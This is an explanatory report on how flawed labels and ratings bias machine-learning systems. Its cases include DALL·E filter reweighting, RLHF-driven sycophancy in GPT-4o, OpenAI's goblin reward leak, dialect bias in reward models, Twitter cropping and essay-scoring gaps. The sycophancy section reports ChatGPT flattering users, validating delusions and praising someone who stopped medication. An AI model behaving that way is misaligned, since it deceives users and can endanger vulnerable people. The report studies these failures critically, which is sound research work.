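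#### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI kept the filters and gave more weight to the kinds of pictures the filters had made scarcer. OpenAI illustrates this with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter that removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures leaves a collection that is two-thirds cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

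Real pictures don't come sorted into such groups, so the company calculated a weight for each one:

1. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections.
2. It trained a new classifier to predict which collection a picture had come from.
3. For each picture in the filtered collection, it calculated the weight

   *w* = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

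4. It multiplied the picture's contribution to the generator's training by *w*.

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one, so their weight is 1.5. Cats get half that weight, 0.75, because the filtered collection has twice as many cats as dogs.

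The new classifier had to be fairly crude. OpenAI wanted it to recognise broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer, and a very accurate classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from those in the unfiltered collection by only 1%, one up and one down. (OpenAI gives the figures in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which word went up.) When OpenAI trained the filtered generator further with the weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered generator's on the examples the company had found. Reweighting removed most of the measured bias that the filters had added, but it was not meant to correct the original collection, which already produced too many male chief executives. It also cannot restore a kind of picture that a filter has removed entirely.

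#### Labels or source pictures?

OpenAI suggested two causes but did not estimate how much each contributed. First, the original collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would have removed more images of women. Second, the classifiers may have been biased "either due to implementation or class definition", despite efforts to prevent this. A poor definition of "sexual" would be a fault in the label categories, but "implementation" could cover many things besides labels.

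The filters removed about 5% of the collection, mostly pictures that broke none of OpenAI's rules. The company had chosen thresholds that would produce such mistakes, so their number does not show that the labels were bad. OpenAI could have separated the two causes by having people check samples of the removed pictures of men and women and comparing how many were harmless. The experiment with the two generators is strong evidence that the filters caused the skew, but the label explanation is only a hypothesis from people with inside access.

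The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that for the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves, relaxing the broad ones for sexual and violent pictures and adding narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. OpenAI again attributes that bias to both the source pictures and biases that the classifier "may have learnt". In an early trial, most of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were white, young and female. The trial also reflected what users asked for, so this doesn't prove that the new filters overcorrected.

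OpenAI also built a new classifier to block racy pictures that DALL·E 3 produced. At first, OpenAI labelled each training picture by whether a text filter had judged the user's request unsafe, but unsafe requests often led to harmless pictures. It then relabelled the pictures using raciness scores from Microsoft, whose image service had given much higher scores to women than to men in The Guardian's examples. People checked 1,024 pictures to choose the cut-off score. On one test set, the relabelling reduced the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6%. That rate combines pictures of men and women, so it cannot be used to tell whether the new classifier learned Microsoft's bias.

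## How did flawed ratings distort chatbots?

Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and a fault in the ratings can change how a chatbot talks to everyone. In April 2025 ChatGPT began flattering users after OpenAI made changes that included adding a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A year later OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality. Researchers have also found that some of the models that score chatbots' answers give lower scores to African American English. But those results are inconsistent, and nobody seems to have shown that such scores changed a deployed chatbot.

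### From ratings to a chatbot

Preference data consists of judgements about which answer is better. Typically an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

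P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake. Answer A agrees with the mistake, answer B corrects it, and 70 of 100 annotators choose A. The formula gives 0.70 when r(A) is about 0.85 higher than r(B), so the reward model learns a gap of about that size. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

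The developer then uses the scores to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them with reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

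This can turn a modest preference among annotators into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If the chatbot in the example could give only those two answers, and originally agreed with the mistake 10% of the time, training would have these effects:

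| Strength of training (β) | Chance of agreeing with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 88% |

Sycophancy is the usual name for this habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. It depends on how strongly annotators prefer one answer over another, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons annotators favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45, and in the tenth they favour the correction by 95 to 5. Shapira and colleagues average the logarithms of the odds, which in this example gives the correcting answers a slightly higher reward overall.

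The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring chatbot answer from larger sets, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the scores can lead chatbots to agree with users' mistakes, but the researchers did not retrain the reward models on corrected ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the fault came from the annotators.

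### What happened to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April, and users soon complained that the chatbot's praise was absurd. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

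Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) collects several more worrying answers. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another wrote that the chatbot began calling them a messenger from God after an hour of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

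OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Its initial post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

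Adding a signal can make a chatbot favor flattery even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points, but if the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights or explained how it turned thumbs into a score.

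A user who gives a thumbs-up probably did like the answer, so the rating isn't a mistake in the way that a misread tweet is. The developer's error was to use it as a proxy for a good answer, because people may like being told that their business plan is brilliant. The resulting bias favours agreement with whoever is using the chatbot and does not target a particular group. By the definition given earlier, this is label error but not necessarily label bias.

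The person who gives the thumbs-up usually also wrote the prompt, which may distort the ratings further. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, so someone whose question rests on a misconception would be an especially poor judge of an answer that corrects it. They call this a conjecture and have not tested it.

### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

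OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model. These trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They were poorly suited to catching this fault because thumbs ratings had also helped to train the update. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. A developer who tests a toxicity filter against the labels that trained it has much the same problem.

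Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in a trial preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results, and later called that decision wrong.

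The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had created a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI meant only that sycophancy wasn't on the testers' formal list.

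### How much the thumbs explain

The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

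The New York Times is more definite, reporting that teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Either way, the explanation comes from people with inside access and belongs in the middle evidence grade. OpenAI could have tested it by retraining the update without the thumbs reward, but has not published such an experiment.

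The version OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". If the thumbs reward was new in the April update, something else must have caused the flattery in GG.

It isn't clear how new the reward was. OpenAI had collected thumbs data for a couple of years, and Willison (2025), a developer, was surprised that the company had apparently never used it this way, as he wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name. But OpenAI's initial post mentions thumbs among the signals it uses to teach its models, so those ratings may already have played some part.

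Evidence from another chatbot supports the idea that users reward agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. It used a model to flag those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Ratings also miss any regret that users feel only after giving them.

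The users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid answer. The study also tested a reward model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such distortions, choosing answers by this model's scores neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse. Users' approval can therefore be a bad guide, but a reward model does not necessarily repeat the fault.

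### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems even when trial results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. Its initial post said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

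GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Even if OpenAI removed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training, it could still favour flattery if it chose between versions by how often people came back.

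The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update alone can't explain these cases, because it was live for only a few days. Mental health professionals told the reporters that constant validation may be most dangerous for people prone to delusions.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that the company traced in more detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. The models used both words in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for its source.

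ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions to use playful language explained some of this, but they did not call for goblins.

OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. Training had therefore taught the model to mention creatures to sound nerdy.

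This did not yet explain why a third of the goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. But as the creatures became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company thinks the habit then spread further by a loop:

1. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mentioned goblins.
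2. The model produced more answers with goblins in them.
3. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. Models trained on those examples mentioned goblins more readily, whatever personality the user had chosen.

A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

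OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet goblins appeared in its responses more than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning them.

This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o because it includes measurements of the reward and of the habit as it spread. It falls short of the top grade because OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reward. OpenAI also didn't say whether people or a model had produced the scores. The case shows that a small mistake in one reward can affect users who never chose the feature it was for, and that the effect can persist after the feature is removed.

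### Do reward models penalise dialect?

A reward model's tendency to score one group's language lower can be hard to notice, so researchers have looked for it by giving reward models the same text in two dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models. They took 1,843 prompts with better and worse answers from a standard benchmark and translated them into African American English (AAE) using a set of rules. They also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets in AAE with equivalents in mainstream English.

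Cohen's *d* measures the differences in score. A value of 0 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Positive values mean higher scores for mainstream English.

| | Rule-based translations | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of *d* across the 17 models | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Models scoring mainstream English significantly higher | 17 | 6 |
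| Models scoring AAE significantly higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |

The translated texts suggest a strong and universal bias, while the human-written ones suggest no consistent bias. Flaws in the translations may partly explain the difference. Speakers of AAE had rated text from one of the translation methods only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contained "uploat" for "upload". A reward model might give such text a lower score for its spelling, whatever the dialect. Adding a similar number of odd spellings to the mainstream English texts would have helped to separate the effect of spelling from that of dialect. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because tweets without a prompt look nothing like a chatbot's answers.

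After translation, the reward models were also worse at recognising the better answer. Their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was significant for 12 of the 17 models. For example, one model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

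For replies to the same AAE prompt, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above its AAE translation, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to answer AAE in mainstream English. Some users might prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

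Newer reward models show a weaker and less regular pattern. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten of them reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently overall, but the effects were small (0.25 at most) and inconsistent. Algorithm problems got higher scores in standard English, while logic and planning problems got higher scores in AAE. The test varied the dialect of the question, whereas chatbot training compares answers to the same question, so a reward model could score every AAE question lower without affecting what the chatbot learns.

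Neither study shows that annotators disliked AAE. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data used to train the reward models, and think this under-representation may partly explain the loss of accuracy. They did not have annotators rate the same answers in both dialects, or test, as Sap and colleagues had with tweets, whether ratings changed when annotators knew the dialect.

Elle found that all the model families tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less well when the problem was in AAE. Some of the gap probably arises before anyone rates an answer. In nine smaller public models with no preference training, the average loss was 0.56 higher on AAE text, or about 75% higher perplexity.

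*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a related preference in six language models, all of which gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English even after a passage in AAE. The models differed when they had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

None of this work traced a biased rating through a reward model into a chatbot that people use. Doing so would require a second chatbot trained on corrected scores, as well as a company's preference data or at least its reward model.

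### Whose preferences do chatbots learn?

The preferences used to train early chatbots were largely the developer's own. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT, a model the company had trained with human feedback, was now the default on its service for developers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes InstructGPT's creators as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. High agreement among annotators chosen this way is weak evidence of what the public would prefer.

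Less is known about current chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. It lists as open questions who these people are and whether they follow their instructions or their own values. Models also supply some of the judgements.

Researchers can get around this secrecy by having a reward model score answers to survey questions and checking whose answers score highest. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with Americans' answers to 493 opinion questions. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South with less formal education. The ranking of demographic groups also tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models.

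That result is surprising to anyone who expects reward models to reflect the views of people who work in technology, but I wouldn't conclude that Southerners did the ratings. A reward model also reflects opinions from the language model it is built on. And a reward model that scored every answer about equally would appear closest to whichever group was most divided.

The choice of answers can limit what annotators can express. In a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four model-generated answers to each of several everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, or a balance between them. They then had 21 language models answer the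 same prompts. In English, the models' answers covered the values of only 41% of participants.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since people picked from answers selected to differ while the models answered freely. But the finding matters for preference data because annotators normally choose between answers written by a model. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. A bereaved person who wanted religious comfort would usually have had to choose between four secular replies. As with a form that offers only "man" and "woman", even a careful annotator could have no way to give the right answer.

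Training on such choices cannot teach a model the preferences of people whose views are missing from the answers, even if those people are among the annotators. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with PRISM, a dataset with an unusually varied group of annotators. Four standard training methods struggled to learn traditional or security-minded preferences from it. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers with diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and all four methods did much better.

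Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one, especially about values. In its analysis of two preference datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, and some of the others may have had good reasons to find the questions hard. But developers would get a noticeably different idea of harm depending on whether they trained on the data with or without the least consistent annotators.

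## Which well-known failures have not been traced to labels?

Several failures that people blame on biased labels have a better explanation or no established one. Google Photos tagged two Black people as gorillas in 2015, probably because its training data had too few pictures of Black people. Facebook never explained why it showed a prompt about primates after a video of Black men. Twitter measured a racial bias in its automatic image cropping but did not test whether the training labels contributed. In automated essay grading, the best-known gaps are between machine and human scores, and these would not appear if the machine simply copied its graders.

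### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In May 2015, Google launched Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied on Twitter about two hours later and asked to examine Alciné's account to find out what had happened.

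Google's first fix failed, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so the company stopped the app from using the tag. Rappler quotes Zunger as promising longer-term work on words to avoid in photographs of people and on "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". That hints at a cause, but Google named none in its apology and never published what it had found.

The best-supported explanation came eight years later, in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Two former employees who had worked on the technology said that Google had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people, so it confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. They also said that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. On this account the fault was under-representation, and every picture labelled "gorilla"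 may well have shown a gorilla. The explanation belongs in the middle evidence grade, although the newspaper did not name the former employees and they gave no figures.

The block lasted much longer than the original fault. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches of 40,000 pictures returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", though the app could still find baboons and orangutans. Google confirmed it was blocking the four words. In 2023 The New York Times could not find baboons or orangutans either, which suggests Google had widened the block. A spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates.

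Blocking a word works whatever caused the error, so it doesn't show what the cause was. It also prevented outsiders from checking whether Google's longer-term work had succeeded. Google said it had diversified its image collections, but The New York Times also reports that, years after the Photos error, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company fixed this before customers had access.

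### Facebook's "primates" prompt

In September 2021 Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot of a Facebook prompt offering to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The prompt had appeared with a Daily Mail video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers. NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that Facebook apologised the next day for an "unacceptable error", disabled its topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause. The video had been online since June 2020, but nobody outside the company knows how long the prompt had been appearing.

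In a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men*, a Facebook spokesperson admitted that the company's AI was "not perfect" but did not explain the error. Facebook does not seem to have published any findings since.

This case may resemble Google's only superficially, though people often treat it as a repeat. Software that recommends topics could use the pictures in a video, its caption, the comments below it or what its viewers watched next. Only some of these would involve annotators, and Facebook did not say which ones its feature used. There is therefore no explanation to place in any of the three evidence grades.

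### Where people look in a picture

Twitter's case is much better documented, and it did involve a kind of label. From 2018 Twitter used a model to crop the previews of users' pictures. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's own study, explains that the model learned from three public collections of pictures with records of where people had looked, which served as labels. The model predicted how strongly each point in a new picture would draw people's gaze, and Twitter cropped the picture around the point with the highest score, using gaze as a proxy for what mattered in the picture.

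In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop showed a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one. Twitter replied in Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias. Those tests had combined a face from each of two groups into one picture and recorded which face the model preferred, 200 times for each pair of groups. That was too few. With 200 trials, the 95% margin of error around an even split is

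1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. If the model really favoured one group 54% of the time, such a test would miss it about four times in five.

Yee and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. The table combines their results with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An unbiased model would choose each person 50% of the time.

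| People in the picture | Person the model favoured | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | The woman | 58% |
| A white person and a Black person | The white person | 54% |
| A white woman and a Black woman | The white woman | 57% |
| A white man and a Black man | The white man | 52% |
| A white woman and a Black man | The white woman | 63.5% |

One of several explanations the researchers considered was Twitter's rule of choosing only the highest-scoring point. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, the system picks the first every time, and everyone who posts that picture gets the same crop. The rule turns tiny differences in score into all-or-nothing results, but it doesn't explain why white faces tended to score higher.

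Contrast with the background might explain the preference for white faces. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. A user's informal test with faces on a plain white background had also shown a preference for Black people. These results suggest that a face's surroundings affected its score, though the researchers call their explanations suggestive, not conclusive.

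Users had also complained that the model cropped pictures to women's bodies. The researchers examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and found at most three in each group where the crop missed the head. Those crops usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers acknowledged that a crop to a woman's chest could still demean her, even if the lettering on her clothes caused it.

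They did not study whether the gaze records contributed to the bias. Someone could check whether viewers in the three collections tended to look first at white people or at women in pictures of mixed groups. If they did, the records would measure gaze accurately but still be a poor guide to whom a preview should show. Flawed labels are therefore a possible but untested explanation for the bias in Twitter's crop.

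Twitter removed the crop instead of correcting the model, concluding that cropping was "a decision best made by people". It began showing photographs with standard proportions in full to some phone users in March 2021 and to everyone that May, with a preview before posting. Yee and colleagues argued that equal cropping rates across groups would not have been enough, since cutting someone out of a picture means something different if the caption is about engineers than if it is about criminals. Other companies' tools may have similar faults. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, which examined tools from Twitter, Google and Apple, also reports racial and gender biases in which faces the tools kept.

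### Why Gender Shades points to missing faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. They built a new collection of faces balanced by gender and skin type, using a dermatologists' scale to judge skin type. According to a summary of the paper, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

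The usual explanation is that the companies trained their services on too few darker-skinned faces, especially women's. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two public collections that researchers used to test face analysis were lighter-skinned. Training collections with a similar make-up would have contained few examples of darker-skinned women.

Collections like these also hide the problem from developers who test on them. Suppose a service misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people. On the second collection its overall error rate would be

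0.862 × 1% + 0.138 × 20% ≈ 3.6%,

so a developer who looked only at the total would think the service was right more than 96% of the time.

Wrong labels are a less likely cause of gaps this large. A classifier that picks the more likely answer can tolerate some random mistakes, so annotators would have had to mislabel most of the darker-skinned women in some group that the classifier could recognise. Annotators who judge gender by sight do make mistakes, but they are unlikely to have made so many.

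The companies' training data was not public, so the explanation that it lacked darker-skinned faces is an inference. Two test collections lacked such faces, but that does not prove the training data did. A company could test the explanation by adding correctly labelled photographs of darker-skinned women and retraining, as the engineer with the smile detector did in Suresh and Guttag's example. Microsoft later removed gender classification from its face service, which ended the errors there but did not show what had caused them.

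### When the machine disagrees with its graders

Essay-scoring software learns directly from human grades, so it seems an obvious place to look for copied prejudice. The testing company ETS developed a program called e-rater and used it on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. ETS gave e-rater thousands of essays that people had already scored. The program measures features such as length, vocabulary, organisation and the number of grammar errors, and calculates

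score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is a feature and the weights *w* are those that best reproduce the human scores.

ETS repeatedly checked whether e-rater treated groups differently. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* found no substantial differences for most groups, but e-rater gave people in mainland China higher scores than human raters did and gave African Americans lower ones. A follow-up by Ramineni, Williamson and Weng at ETS used essays from 2009 and 2010. These were the average scores, out of 6, for essays that discussed a general issue:

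| Group | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test centres in mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Test centres in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Test centres in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.04 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

The gap for African Americans was larger on essays that asked people to evaluate an argument. In one sample, their essays averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

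E-rater cannot simply have inherited these gaps from the graders, because the gaps are differences between its scores and the human scores that served as its labels. If human raters unfairly took half a point off every essay from one group and the machine copied them perfectly, the human and machine averages for that group would both be half a point too low, and there would be no gap between them.

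Biased grades could still produce a gap indirectly. If raters were harsh on essays from China because of something e-rater did not measure, e-rater would score those essays higher than the raters did because it had not learned their bias. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) therefore considered whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*.

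Most of the evidence suggests that the fault lay in e-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer, rather than in the human scores used to train it. ETS had five expert raters rescore 403 of the essays on which human and machine disagreed most. Their review suggested that e-rater was too lenient about language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. Essays from mainland China were longer than average and contained more errors, but they scored well on vocabulary and organisation. The human raters seemed to apply conditional rules. For example, a rater might refuse to give more than a 3 to an essay with serious grammar errors, however long it was. E-rater added up its scores for separate features, so length could make up for bad grammar.

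In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) offer another explanation, that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, correct English. Human raters were trained to mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognise it. This would explain why Taiwan, where people speak the same language, had almost no gap. It also fits the smaller gap on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to use.

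ETS dealt with the problem by using e-rater only as a check. If its score was within half a point of the human rater's, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. The company estimated that 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need more than one human score.

This arrangement was slightly less accurate than combining the human and e-rater scores. In a study of 5,950 people who took the test twice, a combined score from one human and e-rater predicted the other result to within half a point 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a human score that e-rater had checked. But combining the scores would have put e-rater's group differences into people's results. The check also misses biases that a rater and e-rater share, because their scores agree and nobody else reads the essay.

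### Grading by language models

The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 experiment in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, grade 13,121 school essays using the human raters' scoring guide but no graded examples. The human raters gave the essays an average of 3.7 out of 6, and GPT-4o gave them 2.8. For Asian American students the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, so GPT-4o scored them about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, compared with about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students.

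Johnson and Zhang did not know why GPT-4o lowered Asian American students' scores the most. It may be because GPT-4o rarely gave high scores. It awarded three 6s, while the human raters awarded 732. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection, so their scores had the most room to fall. If GPT-4o had cut every group's average by the same proportion as the overall average, Asian Americans would have averaged about 3.25, which is close to what they got. Comparing essays from different groups that had received the same human score would show whether any penalty remained.

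Later studies examined what affects the models' scores. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked a model to guess whether a writer's first language was English. When it guessed correctly, its scores were further from the human ones for non-native writers than for native writers, but they were closer when it guessed wrongly. Gender made little difference. The guess may not have caused the errors, because an essay with obvious signs of another language may be both easier to identify and harder to score.

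Changing the text directly gives clearer evidence. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered only the writing style of answers to mathematics, programming and essay tasks, and had two open models grade both versions. The change significantly affected grades in three of nine conditions for Llama 3.3 and four of nine for Qwen 2.5. Style is a legitimate part of an essay grade, but it should not lower a mathematics grade when the reasoning is the same.

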